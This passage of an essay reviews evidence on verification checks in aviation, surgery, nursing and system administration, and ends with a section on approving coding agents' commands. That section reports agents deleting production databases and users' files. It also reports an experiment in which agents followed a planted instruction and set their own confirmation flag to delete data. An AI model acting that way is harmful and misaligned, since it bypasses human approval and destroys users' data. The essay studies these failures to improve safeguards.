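Three US studies used tapes of normal traffic to measure how well the loop works. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) used 47 hours of tape from centres that handle aircraft between airports. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) used 48 hours from the units that guide aircraft towards and away from airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic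 Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) used ten hours, again of traffic between airports.

| Study | Traffic | Instructions | Readback errors | Errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi | between airports | 3,576 | 27 (0.8%) | 3 (11%) |
| Cardosi and colleagues | near airports | 9,409 | about 1% | 40% |
| Lennertz and colleagues | between airports | 1,169 | 9 (0.8%) | 2 (22%) |

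Pilots made errors at almost the same low rate in all three, but controllers near airports missed a much larger share of those errors. The 11% and 22% figures are based on only three and two missed errors, so the difference between them means little, but the gap between 11% and 40% is probably real. Controllers near airports issued about 196 instructions an hour on these tapes, compared with 76 in the 1993 study, so they had less time to listen to each reply.

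In the 1993 tapes, instructions with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the errors. Cardosi suggests that controllers split long messages in two.

Controllers were worse at noticing who had answered. In 29 cases on the 1993 tapes, the pilot replied with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and only 39% of these discrepancies led to a correction. Some were surely slips of the tongue by the right pilot. But a pilot who accepts an instruction meant for another aircraft can read it back perfectly, so checking only the content will miss the error, as it would if an administrator typed a correct command on the wrong server.

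Readback error rates depend heavily on what researchers count as an error. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) scored 51 hours of tape more strictly and classed about 71% of pilots' responses as faulty. Nearly all of the faulty responses only left something out, and about 4% of all responses contained a wrong or transposed item. Pilots leave out things that controllers may not need to hear. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) quotes an exchange at New York's Kennedy airport in which a pilot did not repeat an instruction to turn right onto a taxiway. The controller let the omission pass, perhaps because the right turn was the obvious way to the runway.

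Most uncorrected readback errors do no harm, since the pilot may have heard correctly and misspoken, or someone may notice the mistake later. Chen and colleagues estimate that US airports have one runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without permission, for every 163,000 uncorrected errors. This probably understates the risk of each error. The arithmetic works only if about 500 control towers produce errors at the same hourly rate day and night for six years, but that rate comes from studies that left out the quietest hours. If there were fewer errors in total, each would carry a higher risk.

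A readback also puts the same value in the recording twice, in two voices, so a program can compare them. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2*, a 2023 paper on speech recognition for air traffic control, cites a system that detected 81% of readback errors in real recordings from Icelandic airspace. In an example from *SCOPE* (2026), a pilot told to turn to heading 330 read back "30". One component of the software accepted the reply, but a language model correctly rejected it. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) describes a model that extracts the call sign, command and value from each side before comparing them. When an operator works alone, there is no second version to compare with the call unless the recording also shows what the operator was supposed to check.

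### The surgical checklist

Medicine borrowed the checklist from aviation and tested it in far larger studies. Surgical teams go through the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most items are checks on things somebody should already have done, such as confirming the patient's identity or giving an antibiotic.

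In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied eight hospitals in eight countries. They compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist, which takes a few minutes to read, with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell by nearly half, from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

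*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) found no statistically significant change in deaths or complications. The study used health records from 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations, to compare the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. The data are compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with deaths nearly halving as they had in the eight hospitals.

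Both studies compared the same hospitals before and after the checklist was introduced, so neither can separate its effect from that of other changes. Surgery tends to become safer over time anyway. The eight hospitals had also volunteered for a project with training and observers, and staff may take more care when they know someone is collecting data on safety. Patients at these hospitals initially died about twice as often as those in Ontario, which left more room for improvement.

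The most important difference is probably what "using the checklist" meant. Ontario's hospitals reported using it for nearly every operation, but no one could tell from the records whether a team had stopped, looked and answered or whether a nurse had filled in the form while everyone else carried on. Even in the eight hospitals, where observers tracked six basic safety steps, the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to only 57% after the checklist was introduced. The Ontario result is therefore weak evidence against the checklist as its designers intended it, but fairly strong evidence that ordering hospitals to adopt one does not quickly save many lives.

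A simulator allows a better-controlled comparison. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Arriaga and colleagues had 17 operating-room teams deal with 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest or severe bleeding. Each team had checklists for some emergencies, chosen at random, and worked from memory for the others. They missed 6% of the life-saving steps with a checklist and 23% without one.

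Random assignment rules out most of the alternative explanations for the hospital studies' results. But these checklists were closer to do-lists, for rare events in which people under stress forget what comes next. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether teams benefit from repeatedly verifying routine work. The teams also knew that researchers were watching them.

### A pause before cutting

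Surgeons who remove a gallbladder through small incisions must cut the cystic duct, which leads out of it. If they mistake the main bile duct for the cystic duct, they can severely injure the patient. To avoid this, they are supposed to obtain the "critical view of safety" before cutting, by clearing away tissue until they can see that only two structures enter the gallbladder and that its lower part is separated from the liver.

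In *Intraoperative Time-Out to Promote the Implementation of the Critical View of Safety*, Mascagni and colleagues (2021) asked surgeons at one hospital to stop for five seconds before cutting and point out the criteria for the critical view aloud. Reviewers then judged 343 videos, about half from the year before the rule and half from the year after. The share of operations that achieved the view rose from 15.9% to 44.1%, excluding those in which the surgeon switched to a safer alternative.

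Surgeons also switched to an alternative more often, in 15.7% of operations, up from 8.2%. This suggests that the pause was a real check, since some surgeons seem to have changed the plan because they disliked what they saw. This is again a before-and-after comparison at a single hospital, and bile duct injuries are too rare for 343 operations to show whether the rule prevents them. More than half of the later videos still lacked the full view.

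The pause is the practice in this section closest to what a recorded demonstration would need. The surgeon points at something visible on camera, so a reviewer doesn't have to rely on the surgeon's word.

### Checking by a second person

Hospitals also try to prevent mistakes by having a second nurse check a drug before the first gives it. Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021). Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked more than nine in ten of these, but only 36, or 1%, were checked independently, meaning the second nurse worked out the answer without hearing it from the first. For nearly all the others, the first nurse had already shared information that could influence the second.

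For the doses that required a double check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between checking and errors. They had too few independent checks to tell whether those work better. Foulois's 1911 rule called for independent checks, with the pilot and mechanic comparing results only after both had inspected the aircraft. Challenge and response is less independent because both pilots look at the same control and one hears the other's answer.

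When double checks were optional, errors were less common in the doses that nurses chose to double-check. Nurses may have checked these doses more carefully because they had a reason to, or the nurses who asked for help may have been more careful anyway. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per thousand checks.

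## Confirming a destructive computer command

Pilots and nurses usually have a colleague who can check their work, but computer administrators often act alone. Many programs therefore make the operator confirm a destructive command before it runs. An employer can add its own rule, such as requiring the operator to tell a colleague which server the command will affect. Confirmation gives much less protection if the operator can complete it without looking at what they are about to delete.

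### Forms of confirmation

Take again the administrator whose test and production servers have databases of the same name. The simplest confirmation is a yes/no prompt, such as "Are you sure?" The administrator is sure that they want to drop a database, so they will press Y whichever server they are connected to.

Some programs make the operator type the name of the thing they are deleting. Code-hosting sites often require this before an owner deletes a repository, which holds a project's files and their history. Typing the database's name would not help here, because it is the same on both servers. Typing the machine's name could help if the program does not display it. If the screen reads "Type prod-1 to continue", the administrator can copy the letters without thinking. If the name is hidden, an administrator who believes they are on the test server will type "test-2", and the program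 will not run the command. Hiding the name works even if the administrator never checks which server they are on, so it is closer to an interlock than to a check.

In a dry run, the program lists what a command would delete but deletes nothing. The list shows the real target, but the operator can scroll past without reading it. Similarly, before deleting rows from a database table, an operator can count the rows that match the deletion condition. An operator who expects 40 rows and finds four million will stop, but the count is of little use to someone who had no number in mind. A rule could require operators to write down the number they expect before counting.

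Finally, the operator can say the command and its target to a colleague before pressing Enter. Like a readback, this only exposes errors that the listener can notice. If the colleague cannot see the screen, "dropping the customer database on test-2" will sound sensible even if the operator is connected to a different server.

### The GitLab deletion

On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted most of its live database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains how. The primary database server, db1, handled all the traffic, and the secondary, db2, kept a copy in case db1 failed. That evening a surge in load, which GitLab blamed partly on spam, left the copy too far behind to catch up. The engineers had to empty db2's data directory and copy everything from db1 again.

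At about 23:00 UTC an engineer emptied the directory on db2, as planned. The copying program then hung without a useful error message, and the team spent half an hour changing settings. At about 23:30 an engineer suspected that the failed attempts had left files on db2 and meant to wipe the directory again, but ran the command on db1 instead. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but about 300 GB had already been deleted. In GitLab's first account, quoted by InfoQ (2017), only about 4.5 GB remained.

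The daily backups turned out not to exist. The backup program had been failing, which had gone unnoticed because the mail system rejected its error messages. GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had happened to make for a test about six hours earlier. The site was down for about 18 hours, and the company estimates it permanently lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

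The engineer meant to wipe a database directory and was wrong only about the server. The table starts with the confirmation easiest to complete without looking. The last column is a judgement about that night, since GitLab did not test any of these confirmations.

| Confirmation | Can the operator complete it without looking at the target? | Would it have stopped the command on db1? |
|---|---|---|
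| Yes/no prompt | Yes, with one key | Almost certainly not |
| Dry run | Yes, by ignoring the output | Probably, if the engineer read the output |
| Telling a colleague | Yes, from memory | Only if the colleague saw the host name or the engineer read it aloud from the screen |
| Typing a host name shown on the screen | Partly, by copying it without thinking | Perhaps |
| Stating how much data is there | Only by guessing | Very likely |

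A dry run or a count would have worked because the engineer expected to find almost nothing. The first account describes the directory as "being present (despite being empty)", so 300 GB would have been a shock. The same check would have been much weaker at 23:00, when db2 presumably held a large, outdated copy of the same data, because a count only exposes the wrong target if the right one would give a different result.

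The forms of confirmation also differ in what they add to a recording. Pressing Y leaves the same record on either server. If the operator has to write "expected under 1 GB, found 300 GB", the recording includes the fact the decision should depend on.

GitLab chose none of these forms. It changed the prompts on its servers to make the host more obvious, much as Kelly had done, and worked on its backups. It preferred making data easy to recover over blocking commands, arguing that a safer delete command would protect against only one of many ways to lose data.

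### Typed confirmation in hospitals

No published study appears to have tested whether spoken or typed confirmation reduces errors in system administration. In 2004, *Threats of Human Error in a High-Performance Storage System* called research on human error in large computer systems "an extremely novel field."

The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors sometimes enter a correct order in the wrong patient's electronic record. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, counted cases in which someone placed an order, promptly withdrew it and placed it for a different patient. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes the randomized trial that followed, which compared two checks with a control group that had neither. One group of staff saw the patient's name, gender and age and clicked once to confirm them. Another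 had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could order anything.

Typing the patient's identity reduced wrong-patient orders by 41%, and clicking to confirm it reduced them by less, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016). This is good evidence that typing an identity is better than clicking past it. The result probably carries over to servers because the mistake is so similar, but a doctor can notice a wrong age more easily than an administrator can notice a wrong digit in "db1". The measure also excludes errors that nobody spotted quickly.

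The typing added 6.6 seconds to each ordering session in the trial. A hospital that introduced the same step in its emergency department recorded 35% fewer of these near misses over eight weeks, and staff who knew the system needed about 4 seconds to complete it. A delay of a few seconds matters little to an administrator who deletes a database once a month, but it adds up over a busy shift of ordering.

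Making the target easier to recognise, which is the idea behind GitLab's clearer prompts, may achieve something similar without the delay. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covered more than 2.5 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed the patient's photograph. At a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of an error. Neither study assigned the photographs at random, so patients with photographs may have differed in other ways.

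### What repetition does

Staff place more than 99.9% of orders for the right patient, so asking them to confirm the patient almost never catches an error. People who repeatedly see the same harmless message stop reading it, which psychologists call habituation. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Some of that drop is harmless, because nobody needs 15 seconds to reread a familiar text, but people may also miss a change in the message.

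In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) showed online participants the same dialog many times, then put information essential to the decision in a field that had been irrelevant until then. Some participants saw an ordinary dialog. Others saw versions that blocked the risky button until they waited or did something, such as moving the mouse across the field or retyping its contents with pasting disabled. People who saw the blocking versions were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. The researchers expected retyping to be "quite annoying" and thought it might suit cases where a mistake would be especially serious.

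*Revisiting Pop-Up Fatigue and Approaches to Prevent It* points out that every participant had already seen many repetitions, so the experiment could not measure how much the repetition itself had reduced their attention. It also did not show how long the benefit lasts. Someone who retypes a host name every day may come to do it as automatically as pressing Y. Changing how a warning looks may delay this. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports that small visual changes helped people notice and obey warnings 20% more of the time.

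### Approving an agent's commands

Many programmers now approve or refuse commands proposed by a coding agent instead of typing the commands themselves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found this kind of approval in 15 commercial systems. The user did not choose the command and may not know why the agent proposed it, so the approval prompt requires more attention than an "Are you sure?" prompt about a command the user has just typed.

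Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share of prompts that users of its coding agent accept at 93% in March 2026. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so high acceptance does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and it replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

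Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer, a second model that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' own files were also not at risk, so people may do better at work, but they would have to do several times better to catch even half of the dangerous commands.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked programmers who use AI agents to report how carefully they check the agents' requests. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, where care matters most, though this is also self-reported.

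People can do better when they see few prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user wanted. Those who decided on actions one at a time approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones, which is still high but far lower than in Anthropic's experiment. The small number of prompts probably helped, although the tasks differed in other ways.

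Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

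Anthropic reports that users start a quarter of interactive sessions with confirmation prompts switched off. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 90% of destructive tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools, have no confirmation of their own. Of 41 popular open-source programs and toolkits that run agents, 32 had no approval step by default.

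Some tools required confirmation, but only as a setting that the model could fill in itself. Yao and colleagues gave agents text to read that contained a planted instruction to delete a note. When the tool required the setting and the planted instruction did not mention it, models still supplied it and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts. This resembles an operator recording a check without performing it, because the tool receives "confirm=true" although no person has reviewed the deletion.

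In the 25 applications that Yao and colleagues studied, asking the user before running any tool not marked as safe would reduce the share of cases in which a destructive tool runs unapproved from 60.7% to 5.4%. But among tools that only looked destructive, the share that prompted the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Those extra prompts would be false alarms, which lead people to stop reading the prompts.

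### Deletions by agents in 2026

The PocketOS deletion in April 2026 took about nine seconds. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the company got its data back two days later. The agent used the programming interface of Railway, the company's cloud provider. According to the AI Incident Database, this interface had no confirmation prompt, did not require the name of the item being deleted and did not check whether it belonged to production. Railway also kept the backups on the same storage volume as the database, so a single command removed both.

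PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, complained that Railway should have made someone type the name, according to The Daily WTF. That would help only if a person had to type it, because the agent's command already contained the volume's identifier and the agent could have supplied it again. A prompt that asked for the name without showing it might have worked better. If the agent thought the volume was part of the staging environment it had been working in, it would have answered "staging", and Railway's software could have refused the command. Railway has since given customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, according to Particle News.

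In July a developer let Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 work directly on the database of a personal website. SecurityLab, a Russian news site, reported the incident from the developer's Reddit post. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. It does this using a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the address of the production database instead, and the tool reset all 22 tables. The developer had allowed the agent to run commands without asking, but a confirmation prompt might not have helped, because the command's name suggests a harmless preview and the mistake was in an address later in the line.

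OpenAI investigated several cases that month in which its GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' home directories, the folders that hold their personal files. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the model tried to point the variable `$HOME`, which holds the folder's location, to a temporary folder and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. He said this happened most often when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox (a restricted area for running commands) or automatic review. A user who saw only "delete $HOME" in a prompt could not have told which folder it meant. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that in September an agent deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes because it treated links to other folders as ordinary folders.

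In most of these cases, the command's text gave little sign of which data it would destroy, so a careful reader might well have approved it.

### Reviewing the effects instead

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, propose showing people what a command did to their files and letting them undo it. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm could not be repaired.

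The YoloFS system sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent deletes or overwrites something, YoloFS records the change in a separate area and leaves the original alone. After each command, the agent sees a list of changed files and can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

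Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a destructive side effect, such as a code-checking program that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Anthropic's Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and prompted the user in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes as normal in the other three, including one in which an installer overwrote the project's settings, but the user could still have rejected them. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and needed 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 without YoloFS.

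The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, which made missing files easy to notice. A program stood in for the user, so the results don't show whether a tired person would read the final list or commit it as automatically as they press Y. YoloFS protects only files on the local machine, so it could not have reversed the PocketOS deletion, which took place on the provider's servers. An agent that has learned to run a command first and inspect the damage afterwards would be dangerous on a server with no undo, even though it would be safe under YoloFS.

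## How true and how complete a spoken record is

An operator can make a spoken call, like many other confirmations, without looking at the target. A recording of calls can therefore include checks the operator did not make. It can also omit checks the operator made but did not call. Accident investigators have found the first problem on cockpit voice recorders. People rarely notice the second, and much of the evidence on it comes from psychologists who asked people to say what they were thinking.

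### Two answers on cockpit voice recorders

On 31 August 1988, Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, a Boeing 727, crashed moments after take-off from Dallas-Fort Worth, killing 14 of the 108 people aboard. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported testimony that the flap lever was in the retracted position. Yet when the crew went through the checklist, the second officer said "flaps" and the first officer answered "fifteen fifteen green light". His answer meant that the lever and the dial both showed 15 degrees, and that a light confirmed the position of the slats, the movable panels on the front edge of the wing.

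The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, measured less than a second between the challenge and the answer on the tape, according to Degani and Wiener. That left little time to look at a lever, a dial and a light. The tape doesn't show whether the first officer had looked at them earlier, or had glanced at the lever and seen the expected setting. It does show that the answer was false, and that it came too quickly for the first officer to have looked carefully in reply to the challenge.

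Air Florida Flight 90 is a stranger case, because the captain's checklist answer was true. On 13 January 1982 the Boeing 737 was waiting to leave Washington in heavy snow. FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, an accident summary by the US aviation regulator, reports that the captain answered "off" when the checklist reached "anti-ice", the system that keeps ice out of the engines. Ice then probably blocked the probes that help to measure thrust, so the gauges showed full take-off thrust while the engines were producing much less. The aircraft struck a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people, four of them in vehicles on the bridge. The NTSB listed the crew's failure to use engine anti-ice among the probable causes.

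Anyone checking the captain's call against the switch would have marked it correct, but nobody checked "off" against the weather. The captain may have looked at the switch and judged that "off" was fine, since the aircraft's manual was unclear about using the system on the ground. Or the captain may have given the answer that was right on most days. The crew had little experience of winter operations, and an airline based in Florida presumably seldom needed anti-ice before take-off. The call would sound the same on tape in either case. If the call had to include the reason, such as "off, no snow", it would have been much harder to say that afternoon, when it was snowing.

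Degani and Wiener quote a pilot whose crew made a similar mistake on a hot day with a heavily loaded aircraft. The crew worked out that they needed the flaps at 5 degrees instead of the usual 1, but then set them to 1 and called "flaps 1" on the checklist. The pilot noticed the error halfway down the runway. An administrator could likewise truthfully say "prompt reads prod-1" and then delete the database.

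Such failures contribute to some serious accidents. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a flight-critical task and the checklist did not catch the omission. The count does not separate crews who answered the item falsely from crews who skipped it.

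### What an observer saw on ordinary flights

Accidents are a poor guide to how often pilots answer without looking, because nobody examines the cockpit recording of a flight that lands safely. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports observations of 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, watched from the observer's seat and noted every departure from the written procedures. He recorded 194 in the use of checklists, or about three per flight.

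| What the crew did | Times |
|---|---|
| Used a verification list as a do-list | 48 |
| Answered without looking, answered before looking, or gave a wrong answer | 43 |
| Left out or misworded an item, or did not call the list complete | 42 |
| Started the checklist at a bad time | 31 |
| Ran the checklist from memory | 17 |
| Did not call for the checklist | 13 |

The 43 cases in the second row come closest to a count of unperformed checks in real work. In one, a first officer did not look up from the card to verify switches on the overhead panel. In another, a captain answered "on" about an air supply that was off. A single flight involves many items, and Dismukes and Berman think crews departed from procedure in well under 1% of their opportunities to do so.

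The true number of unperformed checks could be higher. Berman judged where pilots were looking by which way their heads faced, so a pilot who faced the panel but looked elsewhere would have been recorded as checking it. Berman could also have wrongly recorded a missed check when a pilot glanced at the panel without turning. Berman was sometimes too busy writing to see everything, and the crews may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being watched.

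In the 48 cases in the first row, crews set the controls as they read the list instead of beforehand, which would sound much like a proper check on a voice recording. A checklist that a pilot recited from memory would too.

Deviations from checklist procedure were unevenly spread across flights. Berman saw at most two on each of 31 flights, and between three and 13 on each of the other 29. Crews who deviated from procedure more often before take-off also tended to do so afterwards (correlation 0.54). If people who demonstrate computer work differ as much, a few careless demonstrators could account for most of the unperformed checks in a dataset.

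Crews or others corrected only 28 of the 194 departures from checklist procedure. They corrected 10 of the 13 failures to start a checklist, but only one of the 48 cases in which a crew used a verification list as a do-list. A listener notices silence more easily than a response from someone who hasn't done the work. Rank also seems to matter. Monitoring captains corrected 27.9% of all the flying first officer's departures from procedure, while monitoring first officers pointed out 12.1% of the flying captain's. On Air Florida 90, the first officer said "that's not right" during the take-off run, and the captain replied that it was.

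### Why a check that almost always passes decays

An operator gets no reward for a check that finds nothing wrong. If the flaps are in the right position on 999 flights out of 1,000, a pilot who answers without looking is right 999 times. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots' habit of checking can weaken this way without their noticing. Degani and Wiener compare the checklist to a seat belt, which most drivers never need.

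Practice makes a spoken response a less reliable record of a check. A pilot who has heard "flaps" answered with "fifteen" hundreds of times recalls the answer automatically on hearing the challenge. Pilots told Degani and Wiener that the checklist often became a "sing-song". Many also said they had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position and seen it in the right one. A pilot can also remember setting a switch on the previous flight and believe it happened a minute ago.

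A second checklist may not catch an error if the crew expects to find the same thing both times. On a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in 2005, a switch that controls cabin pressure was in the manual position instead of automatic. The crew missed this while preparing the aircraft, on the checklist before starting the engines and on the checklist after take-off. They lost consciousness as the air thinned, and all 121 people aboard died.

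In a 2005 paper about spoken double-checks in hospitals, Toft and Mascie-Taylor named the problem "involuntary automaticity". *Involuntary automaticity* (Toft and Gooderham, 2009) restates the argument that staff who repeat the same spoken check many times, under pressure and short of time, come to pay it only superficial attention while believing they are concentrating. They then act confidently on a result they never properly obtained. This is an interpretation of incidents, not an experimental finding, but it fits what the pilots reported. It also suggests that many false calls are sincere, in which case telling demonstrators to be honest would not prevent them.

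Comparing the calls with the facts would not expose many of the calls made without looking either, because most of them would happen to be true. Suppose that administrators make 100,000 deletions, are on the wrong server in one case out of 1,000, and say "test server" without looking 5% of the time. Of the 5,000 calls made without looking, about five are false. Someone who checked every call against the server's real name would find those five and have no reason to suspect the other 4,995. This comparison can distinguish a real check from a recited one only when there is an error for the check to find.

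### How often people miss rare targets

A related problem arises when people search images for something that is seldom there. In an experiment published by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005, participants searching images somewhat like baggage X-rays missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* summarises a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists read the same breast scans in two settings. They missed 30% of the cancers during their clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a setting where cancers were common. People may miss the rarest targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game whose players spotted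 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

These figures do not apply directly to checklists. A screener has to find an object that could be anywhere in the image, while a pilot knows where the flap lever is and an administrator knows where the prompt is. Reading "prod-1" in a known place is much easier, so an administrator who actually reads it should miss it far less than 30% of the time. But people using a checklist probably also put less effort into looking for things they don't expect.

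There is some dispute about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 people look for tools among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without that key, people missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when 2% did. With it, they missed 4% and 10%, respectively. Many of the people who missed a tool had apparently seen it, but had already pressed the key for "nothing there".

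The experiment had ten people in each group, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect of rarity. But the mistake will be familiar to anyone who has pressed Enter and immediately regretted it. The GitLab engineer stopped the deletion almost at once and still lost most of the database. The chance to correct the last answer, which is very useful in a search task, helps very little after a destructive command unless something delays the command or can undo it.

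Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people do 1,420 searches each and, after a quarter of the searches, asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The result depends on how accurately people judged their own attention.

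An analyst using timing to detect unperformed checks can treat a very fast answer, like the one on the Delta tape, as a reason for suspicion. But a slow answer does not show that the operator was looking, because people whose minds were wandering took longer to answer that there was no target.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to correct people's tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones. Making people wait before answering did not remove this tendency, nor did showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Filming people while they searched made them better at finding targets overall, but they still missed more of the rare ones. Recording administrators at work might therefore make them somewhat more careful without removing the tendency.

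Planting targets works better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When they mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the other displays. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, students mainly improved at finding the kind the researchers planted more often. If this holds for computer work, planting wrong server names would make people look harder at server names, but not necessarily at file paths.

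The results for planted targets are not all favourable. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in an earlier study. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also led to more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. This doesn't contradict Becker and colleagues, because two screeners are a tougher standard than one person working without planted cases. But it suggests that planted cases may add little where a second person is available.

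### Checks that people make but do not call

A recording can also miss checks that the operator made. In *The Impact of Multiple Issues Related to Injection Practice Implementation*, Matsushita and Kobayashi (2013) asked 27 nurses from ordinary Japanese hospitals to prepare and give injections in a mock ward. A ceiling camera and an observer recorded whether the nurses carried out 14 safety steps taken from textbooks and hospital manuals.

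Of the 27 nurses, 20 read the drug's name when they compared the drug with the order sheet, but only seven said it aloud when taking the drug from the shelf. At least 13 nurses therefore read the name without calling it at the shelf, and a sound recording of that moment would make it seem that they had not checked it. The comparison is rough because the two steps come at slightly different moments and an observer cannot be certain that someone is reading silently.

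Each nurse then gave a second injection, with two interruptions. While the nurse was preparing the drug, the patient rang to ask for it. During the injection, another patient in the room, about to fall from a portable toilet, called for help. On average, the nurses carried out 52.7% of the safety steps for the first injection and 40.4% for the second. Incidents, such as a wrong dose, rose from two to nine.

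The interruptions probably explain part of this, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell how much. Every nurse did the interrupted injection second, and it was a different injection, into a vein instead of a muscle. Seven of the nine incidents involved the wrong route, so some nurses may have repeated what they had done the first time. One nurse was involved in three of the incidents. The three steps that nurses did significantly less often all came at the bedside, where most nurses would rightly attend to the falling patient first. Two of these steps were explanations to the patient rather than checks. Completion of the third, checking the injection site or tracing the drip line, fell from 70.4% to 34.6%.

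The number of nurses who said the drug's name aloud at the shelf fell from seven to four, while the number who read it fell from 20 to 18. These numbers are too small to show that people under pressure stop calling before they stop checking. If people do stop calling first, a recording of a busy shift would make the staff look more careless than they were.

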